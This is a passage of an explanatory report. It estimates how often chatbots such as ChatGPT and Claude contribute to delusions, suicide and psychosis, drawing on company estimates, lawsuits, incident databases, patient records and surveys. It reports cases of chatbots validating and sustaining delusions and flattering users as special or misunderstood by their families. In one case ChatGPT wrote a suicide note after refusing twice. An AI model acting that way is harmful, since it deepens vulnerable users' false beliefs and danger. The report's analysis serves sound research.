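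Missed cases are a good reason to treat the count as a lower bound, but only if false alarms are few. The reported range for actualized reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for random sampling error. If Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly found distortion in 1 conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for 300 of the 720 cases.

Some of the 720 cases were minor, such as a user regretting a text message. Some false beliefs also probably predated the conversation, since the most common pattern was for users to seek out the distortion and build on it. The 0.048% figure is therefore a lower bound on the rate of distorted beliefs and actions, and the rate of serious harm could be far lower.

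### Differences by topic

Risk varied widely between subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The share was roughly 5% for society and culture, roughly 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. These percentages include moderate potential, so they are much larger than the figures for severe cases alone.

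The many programming conversations lower Claude's average. If none of them had severe reality distortion potential, the rate in all other conversations would be nearly 0.13%, compared with 0.076% overall. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. That assumes a mix of topics like Claude's and a chatbot that responds as Claude does. A service used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate, and a model better at challenging delusions could have a lower one.

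The topic figures also help explain why public complaints may be a poor guide. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential appeared to become more common over time. Conversations in that set with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints to find them would miss many, as would a database built on user reports.

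### What a transcript leaves out

Privacy restrictions meant that Anthropic's researchers could analyze each conversation only on its own. If a user's belief in a conspiracy grew a little in each of 50 chats, the software could rate each one mild. OpenAI's weekly figures combine a user's messages only within each week, so they cannot distinguish one terrible night from months of getting worse.

ChatGPT now keeps short notes on warning signs from one conversation to the next and uses them to guide its replies. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If companies also used notes like these to count people, they could estimate how many users deteriorate over months, although mistakes in the notes would lead to mistakes in the count.

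Neither company followed up with users. When someone who has written about suicide stops using a chatbot, they may have recovered, switched to a rival product or died. The transcript is the same in each case, so further analysis of it can't show which happened. OpenAI has described AI judges that review millions of conversations for faults in the model's behavior, including faults that users did not appear to notice, and record the perceived impact on the user. These judges also rely on the text alone, so their assessments can't show whether a user later went to hospital.

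The companies also chose what to count. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on sensitive conversations, which gives its definitions some medical basis, but the clinicians agreed on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agree on whether a user is showing signs of psychosis, and that rate could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions they gave to their classifiers, so outsiders can at least examine the definitions and try them on other conversations.

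### Human reviewers and outside checks

People also read some ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI explains in *Helping people when they need it most* that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. According to the same post, ChatGPT responds to suicidal intent automatically, by referring the user to a crisis line. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of messages to search and "cannot keep up".

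The volume makes this easy to believe. Reading just the 9 million weekly messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and none of the threats to others, would take 3,750 people, each reading one message a minute for 40 hours a week. Because the software chooses what reviewers see, they can correct its false alarms but will rarely come across a case it missed.

Companies sometimes have people read chats for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Those readers may see messages from people in distress, but nothing suggests that they count such cases.

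Outsiders cannot repeat either company's measurements because they have no access to the private conversations behind the estimates, but they can test a chatbot with their own accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, none of which received an alert. Parent accounts received alerts only when the linked account already had weeks of such conversations.

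OpenAI disputed the result. Geo News reported that a spokesperson said alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

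If the testers are right, the system that alerts parents misses a large share of teenagers who raise the subject for the first time. OpenAI's prevalence estimates could still be accurate, because the company may use different software for them or set a stricter threshold for contacting a parent. Outsiders can use test accounts to estimate how often ChatGPT fails a scripted teenager, but not how many real teenagers write such messages. Calculating a harm rate would require more than OpenAI's estimates of how often real teenagers are in trouble, because someone would also have to find out what happened to them afterwards.

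Even a perfect count from OpenAI and Anthropic would cover only ChatGPT and Claude. Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, have different users and safeguards. Rates from a general assistant, or from a chatbot used heavily for coding, are a weak guide to what happens when a lonely teenager talks to a fictional companion every evening.

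## Case reports, lawsuits and incident databases

Companies that study conversations rarely learn what happened to the user afterwards, while case reports start from a harm and work back to the conversations. Journalists, support groups, lawyers and volunteers have all collected such cases. As of late 2026, their lists range from about a dozen cases to a few hundred, which is very few compared with more than a billion users.

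### Press and support-group tallies

Press, police and court reports up to October 2026 describe at least 20 users whose deaths someone has linked to a chatbot. Sixteen were suicides, and the others include an overdose and a fatal seizure. This rough count leaves out users who also killed or injured other people. The links vary in strength. Some users had confided in a chatbot for months, while others had only looked up information, as far as police could tell.

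The best-known press tally comes from a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, which the MIT Media Lab excerpts on its website. By November 2025 they had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Some of the other crises may fall short of serious harm as defined here. The count of three deaths also looks low, because plaintiffs had by then filed suits over five suicides that they blamed on ChatGPT. The reporters were presumably using a narrower definition.

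The Times seems not to have updated that tally. On January 26, 2026, it published a different kind of survey, which *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarizes. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, mostly negative, with patients who used chatbots. That figure counts clinicians and can't be converted into a number of patients.

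Other tallies cover only deaths. A news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, written after OpenAI released its October 2025 estimates, counted at least eight deaths linked to ChatGPT. The post that Musk shared in January 2026 alleged nine. The same people probably appear in both counts and in the Times's three, so adding the figures together would count some deaths more than once.

The largest list of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people who have suffered delusions or other psychological harm after using chatbots. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, collects their stories and chat logs. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that the group had stories from 22 countries (cited in Stephen, 2026). According to an undated summary by Audience Intelligence, the group had 414 cases when the BBC reporter Stephanie Hégerty filed a story on the subject.

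The group's count of 414 is about eight times the Times's, probably more because of method than any rise in harm. The group invites people to come forward, whereas reporters have to find them. It also accepts accounts from people who may never have seen a doctor, so the 414 probably include some whose trouble was real but not serious by this report's definition.

Even so, people can join the group's list only if they hear of the group. The Pulitzer Center describes a man called Jim who had never experienced psychosis or mania until he spent time talking to Grok. A few months after he recovered, he bought a phone with a built-in news feed and happened to scroll past an article about Brisson. Someone who never saw such an article might keep thinking they were the only one this had happened to.

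### Lawsuits

Lawsuits give more detail than most press reports because the filings often quote the chats. PolitiFact, for example, drew on court records for a long reply in which ChatGPT told Adam Raine, "I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The table lists private suits whose filing dates are known at least to the month, and there are probably other suits.

| Filed | Plaintiff | Defendant | Alleged harm |
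|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Mother of a 14-year-old in Florida | Character.AI | Suicide |
| August 26, 2025 | Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | OpenAI | Suicide |
| November 6, 2025 | Seven users or their families | OpenAI | Four suicides, three cases of delusions |
| January 2026 | Mother of a 40-year-old man | OpenAI | Suicide |
| March 2026 | Father of a 36-year-old man | Google | Suicide after delusions |
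| May 2026 | Widow of a man killed in a Florida shooting | OpenAI | Killing by a user |
| June 11, 2026 | Mother of a 24-year-old Canadian woman | OpenAI | Suicide |
| October 2026 | Parents of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle | OpenAI | Fatal seizure after she stopped her medication |
| October 2026 | Three users or their families | OpenAI | One suicide, two cases of psychosis |

Fifteen of these suits are against OpenAI. They concern eight suicides, two other deaths and five people with delusions or psychosis.

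The seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 changed the record most. According to aggregoctt's *ChatGPT told them they were special*, a repost of a news report, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was manipulative. In many of the quoted chats, ChatGPT told users that they were special or close to a scientific breakthrough, and that their families could not understand them.

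Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy organization, announced the last three suits on October 16. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT gave them psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Tech Justice Law took part in ten of the 15 suits against OpenAI, so the total depends partly on how many clients a few lawyers can take on. It also depends on whether people recover, since a person who still believes what the chatbot told them has no reason to sue over it.

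In all of these cases, the claim that a chatbot caused the harm is so far only an allegation. Habib's lawyers say that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations that persuaded him life was suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Such a finding would weaken some other explanations, but it would not mean the police found ChatGPT responsible. OpenAI disputes the Raine family's account, arguing that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. Even if both points are true, ChatGPT could still have made his death more likely.

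Settlements do not establish whether a chatbot caused harm. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits over suicides and mental health harms among teenagers, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. The closest a court has come to ruling on the question was in May 2025, when a federal judge refused to dismiss the Florida mother's suit against Character.AI, but that decision only let the case go forward. No court appears to have found, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot caused a user's death.

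The October suits against OpenAI will probably join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, in which a single court handles the issues they share. The proceeding may eventually produce findings based on much better evidence than reporters can get.

In June 2026 several US states also sent OpenAI a subpoena about the safety of its users, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had protective measures in place. By then Florida was suing OpenAI and Altman, according to a video that accompanied CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a report on the Canadian mother's suit. A small Japanese site that records corporate misconduct, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), lists another suit that eight US states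 filed on October 14, 2026. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI deceives parents.

These state actions have not yet added any victims to the count. But a subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records that families and reporters never see, and those records might include complaints from users whose cases are not public.

### How a harm becomes a record

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows how easily a chatbot's link to a death can go unnoticed. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. NPR reported that her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how much danger she was in. She used ChatGPT mostly for tasks such as finding recipes and writing cover letters, but she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

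That prompt told ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*. ChatGPT still suggested a therapist and a crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked.

According to an essay by Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, nobody knew any of this until July, five months after the death, when Rottenberg's best friend thought to open the chat logs. They ran to nearly 1,800 pages. The family had already spent hours going through journals and voice memos, and had checked text messages and her search history. If the friend had not looked, or if Rottenberg had deleted the logs, the family would have gone on believing that she had told no one.

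Someone also had to see a connection and make it public. Reiley happened to be a journalist, and the New York Times published her essay on August 18, 2025. She and her husband chose not to sue, so no court filing would have revealed the case without the essay. Rottenberg's therapist could not have reported a link to ChatGPT, because Rottenberg had hidden her use of it from the therapist too.

The log also made the family much easier to believe, since parents without one could only have reported a suspicion. Reporters were able to show it to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity. She concluded that ChatGPT had answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind, and had not explored why she would not confide in her therapist.

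Reiley thinks that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have let more slip to friends and family, and "might be alive today". This is plausible, because the chatbot Rottenberg was confiding in could not call anyone. The log is strong evidence of what happened in the conversations, but it provides little evidence of whether she would have confided in a person if she had had no chatbot.

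Harms that end in recovery may be even harder to discover, since nobody searches the person's laptop. In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI executives began to get puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Outsiders learned of these emails only when Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported them months later.

Delays like these make any recent count incomplete. Rottenberg's mother published her essay six months after her daughter's death. Mathias Habib's family sued about six months after he died, and the Florida mother sued eight months after her son's death. Many harms from the second half of 2026 will therefore become public only in 2027, if at all.

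### What two databases contain

Incident databases try to gather such cases in one place. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to identify those that describe a harm. Both cover AI of every kind, from chatbots to self-driving cars. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

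Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| Entries found | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |

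Of the 12 entries from 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six describe individual people, some of whom had suicidal thoughts but did not come to physical harm. Three report safety tests in which a chatbot gave a bad answer to a tester. The other three combine many cases or describe a general pattern.

Composites can make a count almost meaningless. A language model estimated how many harms each entry represented, and its estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composites accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, but nobody had established that ChatGPT had harmed those users.

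The number of entries in the AI Incident Database also does not show how many people they cover. *Incident 1253* covers the hundreds of thousands of users a week in OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, while *Incident 1190* concerns only Sophie Rottenberg. Each counts as one entry, although the first covers more people than all the other cases combined.

The OECD monitor also contains duplicates. Its software groups articles over a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to a week later may look like a new event. A suicide can produce articles when it is first reported, when the family sues, and when a reporter writes about the trend. Removing duplicates and composites left only 3 of the 77 matches for 2025.

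The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), an entry in the monitor, treats the crises of several users as one incident. Its summary states that their conversations "directly triggered these harms", but the summary is labelled as AI-generated. A language model wrote it from news stories, and its claim about cause is not a medical or legal finding.

With composites and duplicates removed, both databases show three times as many individual cases in 2025 as in 2024, rising from 2 to 6 in one and from 1 to 3 in the other. Increases this small could easily be due to chance, and the agreement between the databases is weaker evidence because they draw on many of the same articles.

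The cleaned-up lists are also incomplete. By early November 2025, lawsuits and Reiley's essay had linked six suicides in the United States that year to ChatGPT, and these were among the most widely reported cases in the world. The OECD's three remaining cases from 2025 involved four harmed people, so at least two of the six suicides are missing or were among the discarded entries.

Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. If one list has 20 cases, another has 30, and 10 appear on both, the second list includes half of the first. If it also includes half of all cases, the true total is about 60. But this works only if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. A suicide that never made the news would be missing from both databases, so the method would badly underestimate the total here. Hospital records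 would make a better second list.

### Media attention, language and silence

Unlike duplicates, which add cases that don't exist, press coverage can make the total more accurate. An article about chatbot delusions may prompt someone like Jim to recognize a real case. But coverage can also distort the trend and lead families to blame a chatbot that had little to do with a death.

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, attributes the rise partly to greater media scrutiny and points out that journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of that coverage. Just 123 named contributors have supplied 84% of all submissions.

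The number of recorded deaths outside the United States looks suspiciously low. Of the 20 deaths in the rough count above, 15 involved ChatGPT, and at least 11 of those 15 people lived in the United States. Only about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, according to a figure Mengesha and colleagues use. If users elsewhere died at the same rate, and every American case were known, there would be about 50 deaths in other countries, but reports describe at most four.

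Some of that gap may be real, since Americans may use ChatGPT more heavily or for more personal conversations. But much of it probably comes from how cases reach the public. American families can bring product liability suits with the help of specialist lawyers, and English-language newspapers follow the subject closely. The OECD monitor does include stories in other languages. For instance, one of the articles behind the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is from the Chinese newspaper Ta Kung Pao. But that entry is another composite, and an overview of the problem in Chinese doesn't replace reporters finding affected families in China.

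Stigma and privacy reduce the number of documented cases everywhere. Reiley realized how ashamed her daughter had been of being unable to cope, and shame can also keep relatives from telling a reporter about a suicide. A man who has lost his savings and marriage to a delusion may not want anyone to know. Parents may have a child's phone but not the passcode, and chats the user deleted may be unrecoverable.

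Researchers can remove duplicates and composites by reading the entries, as Mengesha and colleagues did, but this doesn't reveal deaths that no one connected with a chatbot. For suicide and delusion, the cleaned-up counts are therefore much more likely to be too low than too high, provided that "harm" means only that a chatbot played some part in the events.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police, prosecutors or reporters have also linked chatbot use to at least eight cases since the start of 2025 in which a user killed someone else or is accused of doing so. In several, investigators found that the suspect had asked a chatbot about killing or disposing of a body. Such questions are useful evidence of intent, but they do not show that the chatbot made the killing more likely.

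The case that did most to change company policy was a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, that killed eight people, six of them children. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the authorities, and some saw the posts as a sign of possible real violence. The company's leaders decided not to report the account because they judged that it did not meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm.

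The public learned of the debate after the shooting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the company then changed its guidelines on when to notify the police. Altman later apologized for the failure to alert the police, according to an Associated Press headline.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April 28, describes how the system now works. Staff who review a flagged conversation may dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The criteria now allow for users who plan violence without mentioning a target, a means and a time in the chat. The post does not name Tumbler Ridge, but this flexibility addresses the kind of judgment OpenAI's leaders made there.

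Public accounts of the ban do not establish whether conversations with ChatGPT made the attacker more likely to kill, since someone who writes about violence to a chatbot may already have intended it. A separate question is whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. It might have, but nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a report about a banned account several months before any crime.

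Even if the answer to both questions is no, the case shows that the public record is incomplete, because OpenAI had information about a potential killer that no newspaper, court or database held. OpenAI had detected the danger and closed the account, but this did not protect the people who were killed. Reports to the authorities would reveal some of this information, though how much depends on what the law requires companies to report.

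### From cases to rates

One well-documented case refutes the claim that chatbots never contribute to serious harm, and a detailed log can show how the harm happens. Rottenberg's log shows that a user may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts while hiding them from everyone who could intervene. Adam Raine's shows how a teenager may come to rely on a chatbot over months. Even without knowing how often such cases occur, an engineer can use them to write a test, and a doctor can ask new patients about their chatbot use.

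Researchers relying partly on the Human Line Project analyzed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users, an average of about 21,000 each. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that they concluded users often start a delusion and the chatbot then keeps it going. In separate interviews with nine people who had been through such a spiral, more than half had first turned to chatbots for practical tasks, so screening out people who come to a chatbot in distress would have missed them.

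Researchers chose the subjects of these studies because something had gone wrong. If chatbots flattered all 19 users, the flattery may have caused their delusions, or chatbots may flatter everyone. To tell the difference, researchers would need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Those logs are hard to get because these people have no support group and no reason to donate their chats.

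The same gap undermines claims about frequency. After reports of delusions spread in 2025, Altman wrote on X that chatbots could cause serious trouble for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes this and reports that mental health professionals told the Times OpenAI might be understating the risk. They cited studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 60 million to 180 million people. The few hundred known cases are consistent with a chatbot harming almost none of these people, or one in a thousand of them, which would be 60,000 to 180,000.

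## Clinical records, surveys and background rates

Medical records cover patients who would never contact a support group, a lawyer or a reporter, so they are a useful check on the few hundred cases that have become public. Researchers in Denmark and the United States have searched such records for signs of harm from chatbots.

### Two searches of patient records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of Aarhus University, searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. The records covered September 2022 to June 2025 and contained more than ten million notes, according to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of "ChatGPT" that the chatbot listed as most common, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers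 read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences.

The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts that a chatbot appeared to worsen, or had asked one about self-injury. Five used chatbots to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. A few others had worse mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Chatbot use could count as "potentially harmful" without causing serious harm, for example if a patient asked a dangerous question but was not injured.

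The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the 54,000 people in the records, or 1 in 1,400, and 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot. The 0.07% figure probably understates the rate among patients who use chatbots, because most of the 54,000 may never have used one and staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use. The 30% figure is probably too high, because a psychiatrist is more likely to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than to record harmless use. Some of the 38 might also have got worse without a chatbot, which would make both figures too high as estimates of the harm caused by chatbots.

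The Danish notes may have missed most patients' chatbot use, judging by a German clinic that asked its patients about it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that 245 of 812 new psychotherapy outpatients (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had any chatbot use in their notes. At the German rate, about 16,000 of the Danish patients would have consulted a chatbot, and the notes would have recorded fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The true number was surely lower, because the German survey ran from October 2025 to March 2026, when chatbots were more popular. But even if only 3% of the Danish patients had consulted one, the notes would have missed about 12 out of every 13 of them.

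If 16,000 Danish patients used chatbots and 30% of them were harmed, the total would be 4,900 instead of 38. This is an extreme case because it assumes staff recorded harmless use as readily as harmful use. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots to greater awareness among staff, so the rise is weak evidence that harm was growing.

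*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It covered the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 73 had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and notes that mentioned AI. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of the 73. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes.

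The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of those in care, or 1 in 7,700. The Danish rate is higher, at 0.07%, but it also counts suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions were 0.020% of the total, so the two searches found fairly similar rates for similar harms. The Vanderbilt rate would be much higher among people with psychotic disorders alone, at about 0.26% if 1 in 20 of the center's mental health patients had such a disorder.

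Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's figures for signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the hospital counted patients whose doctors documented a worsening over more than three years, while OpenAI counted signs of illness in a single week.

The Vanderbilt search may also have missed many cases. A psychologist at the same center told the New York Times about seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, as Becker's Behavioral Health reported. The search found only four times as many cases in the whole center's records, over a period more than three times as long. The psychologist may see unusual patients, or may ask about chatbots more often than colleagues do.

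The Vanderbilt records also help test Masley's assumption that chatbot delusions arise in people who were already prone to them. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in either comparison group, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This mostly supports Masley, but a search of mental health records would miss a healthy person who became deluded and recovered without treatment. The larger share of first episodes may also be partly because doctors tend to take a fuller history when a patient's psychosis is new, which makes them more likely to learn of chatbot use.

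### Clinicians and coroners

Surveys of clinicians can find cases missing from clinical notes. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists to take a survey, and 1,242 responded. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* gives results for respondents whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. Of these, 36% said patients were developing some dependency and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But 68% said patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

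These are percentages of psychologists, and the share of patients affected is much smaller. If each psychologist had 40 such patients, and the 15% who reported delusions had each seen one case, about 1 patient in 270 would have been affected. The low response rate could also distort the result, because psychologists who had just treated a delusion linked to a chatbot had more reason to answer.

JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) describes a smaller survey, with 93 answers to its main question. A third of respondents said they had treated cases in which AI influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. The accompanying summary makes a much weaker claim, that the same third had encountered someone who used AI "for mental-health purposes". Most respondents thought "AI psychosis" was a misleading name for a real concern, and only eight considered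 the phenomenon overblown. Even so, 38 were more optimistic about the benefits of AI for mental health than worried about the risks, while 16 were more worried.

Some clinicians do report how many people they assessed. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusions before the alleged crimes. Few other figures on harm to third parties have a denominator, but this one covers only the defendants one psychiatrist happened to see. At a Nigerian clinic, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* found that three of 28 patients reported worse suicidal thoughts after chats in which they felt rejected or invalidated. Most warnings concern chatbots that agree too readily, but these three cases suggest that cold replies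 can also do harm.

Coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths in England and Wales, could in principle find cases that no doctor saw. When they believe that others could die in the same way, they can issue a "prevention of future deaths" report, and the organization that receives it has to respond. Slides from Government Events (2026) say that coroners are inconsistent in when they issue these reports, and that the official website labels them inconsistently. The slides quote researchers who found that only 1 in 5 suicides were correctly catalogued. A search for chatbots within the suicide category would therefore miss most of the relevant deaths.

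Some deaths may not lead to a report. The coroner Christopher Wilkinson read the exchanges a man had with ChatGPT before he died, and voiced concern about the impact of AI at an inquest in March 2026. But Wilkinson felt unable to act because of AI's growing scope, according to a Guardian story that Patient Safety Learning (2026) excerpts.

### What users report

Population surveys reach people who never see a clinician. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) cites a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, 25% of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. Diel and colleagues report other estimates of roughly 25% to 50%, but some are shares of the whole population and others are shares of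 chatbot users.

"Mental health support" can mean anything from a message sent in a suicidal crisis to a complaint about a roommate. McBain and colleagues propose counting crises, requests for clinical help, and general emotional or relationship talk separately (summarized in epocrates, 2026). Until surveys do this, the number of people who seek support won't reliably indicate how many are at risk.

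It may be an especially poor guide to psychosis. Women in the German clinic had about twice the odds men had of having consulted a chatbot about mental health, and *More youths report using AI chatbots (2026)* gives nearly the same ratio for young people. Yet two thirds of the Vanderbilt patients with worsened psychosis were men. This may be partly because psychosis tends to begin earlier in men, but some users who develop delusions may also have started using the chatbot for something other than support.

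Of 197 patients in the German survey who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one. Thirty-nine of them found it helpful and 82 did not, although patients generally rated chatbots positively for usefulness and trustworthiness. Unhelpful chatbots were not necessarily harmful, and patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis. The sample could make chatbots look worse than they are, because people whom a chatbot had helped enough might never have come to the clinic, or better, because it excluded anyone who had died.

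Ordinary surveys are too small to measure serious harm. If 1 user in 16,000 were seriously harmed each year, as in the hypothetical year discussed earlier, a survey of 11,000 users would contain fewer than one case on average. If 1% of respondents carelessly ticked the wrong box, their 110 false reports would far outnumber the real ones.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The World Health Organization's suicide total works out to about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 108,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 2,100 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

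Altman's 2025 estimate of 1,500 a week was lower mainly because ChatGPT had fewer users then. The current figure could easily be a few hundred higher or lower than 2,100, because users differ from the world population in age, sex and country. For example, young children rarely use chatbots and rarely die by suicide, so the rate among users could be higher than 9 per 100,000.

The table adds a similar calculation for first psychotic episodes, using an assumed rate of 25 per 100,000 people a year. That is within the range studies usually find, though rates vary widely between places.

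| | Suicides | First psychotic episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate per 100,000 people a year | 9 | 25 |
| Expected among 1.2 billion users, per week | 2,100 | 5,800 |
| Expected among 1.2 billion users, per year | 108,000 | 300,000 |
| A change of 1%, per year | 1,080 | 3,000 |

Chatbots would cause about 1,080 deaths a year if they raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, and would prevent as many if they lowered it by 1%. The 16 suicides in the public record are compatible with either effect.

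A 1% change would be hard to see, mainly because nobody knows exactly how many users died or how many deaths to expect. If both numbers were known, 1,080 extra deaths would stand out, since random variation in a yearly total of 108,000 is only about 330 deaths either way. Suicide rates also shift by more than 1% from year to year for reasons such as unemployment or changes in how officials classify deaths.

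A very large effect would be easier to find. If chatbots doubled the risk of suicide for the half of American adults who use them, adult suicides would rise by about 50%, and the increase would be clear in national statistics. But chatbots could be causing or preventing thousands of deaths without a detectable change in those statistics.

Background rates also limit what a chat log can prove. At those rates, roughly 2,100 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in an average week. If 1 in 10 of them had written to it about suicide, relatives could find more than 200 such conversations every week, even if the chatbot had made no difference to any of the deaths. The content of its replies is much better evidence of whether it contributed to a death than the fact that the person used it.

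The 5,800 first episodes of psychosis expected each week don't include relapses. If people with schizophrenia use chatbots as much as everyone else, around 3.5 million of the 1.2 billion users have schizophrenia. Many of them will relapse in any given year, and some will talk to a chatbot during a relapse.

### Separating cause from coincidence

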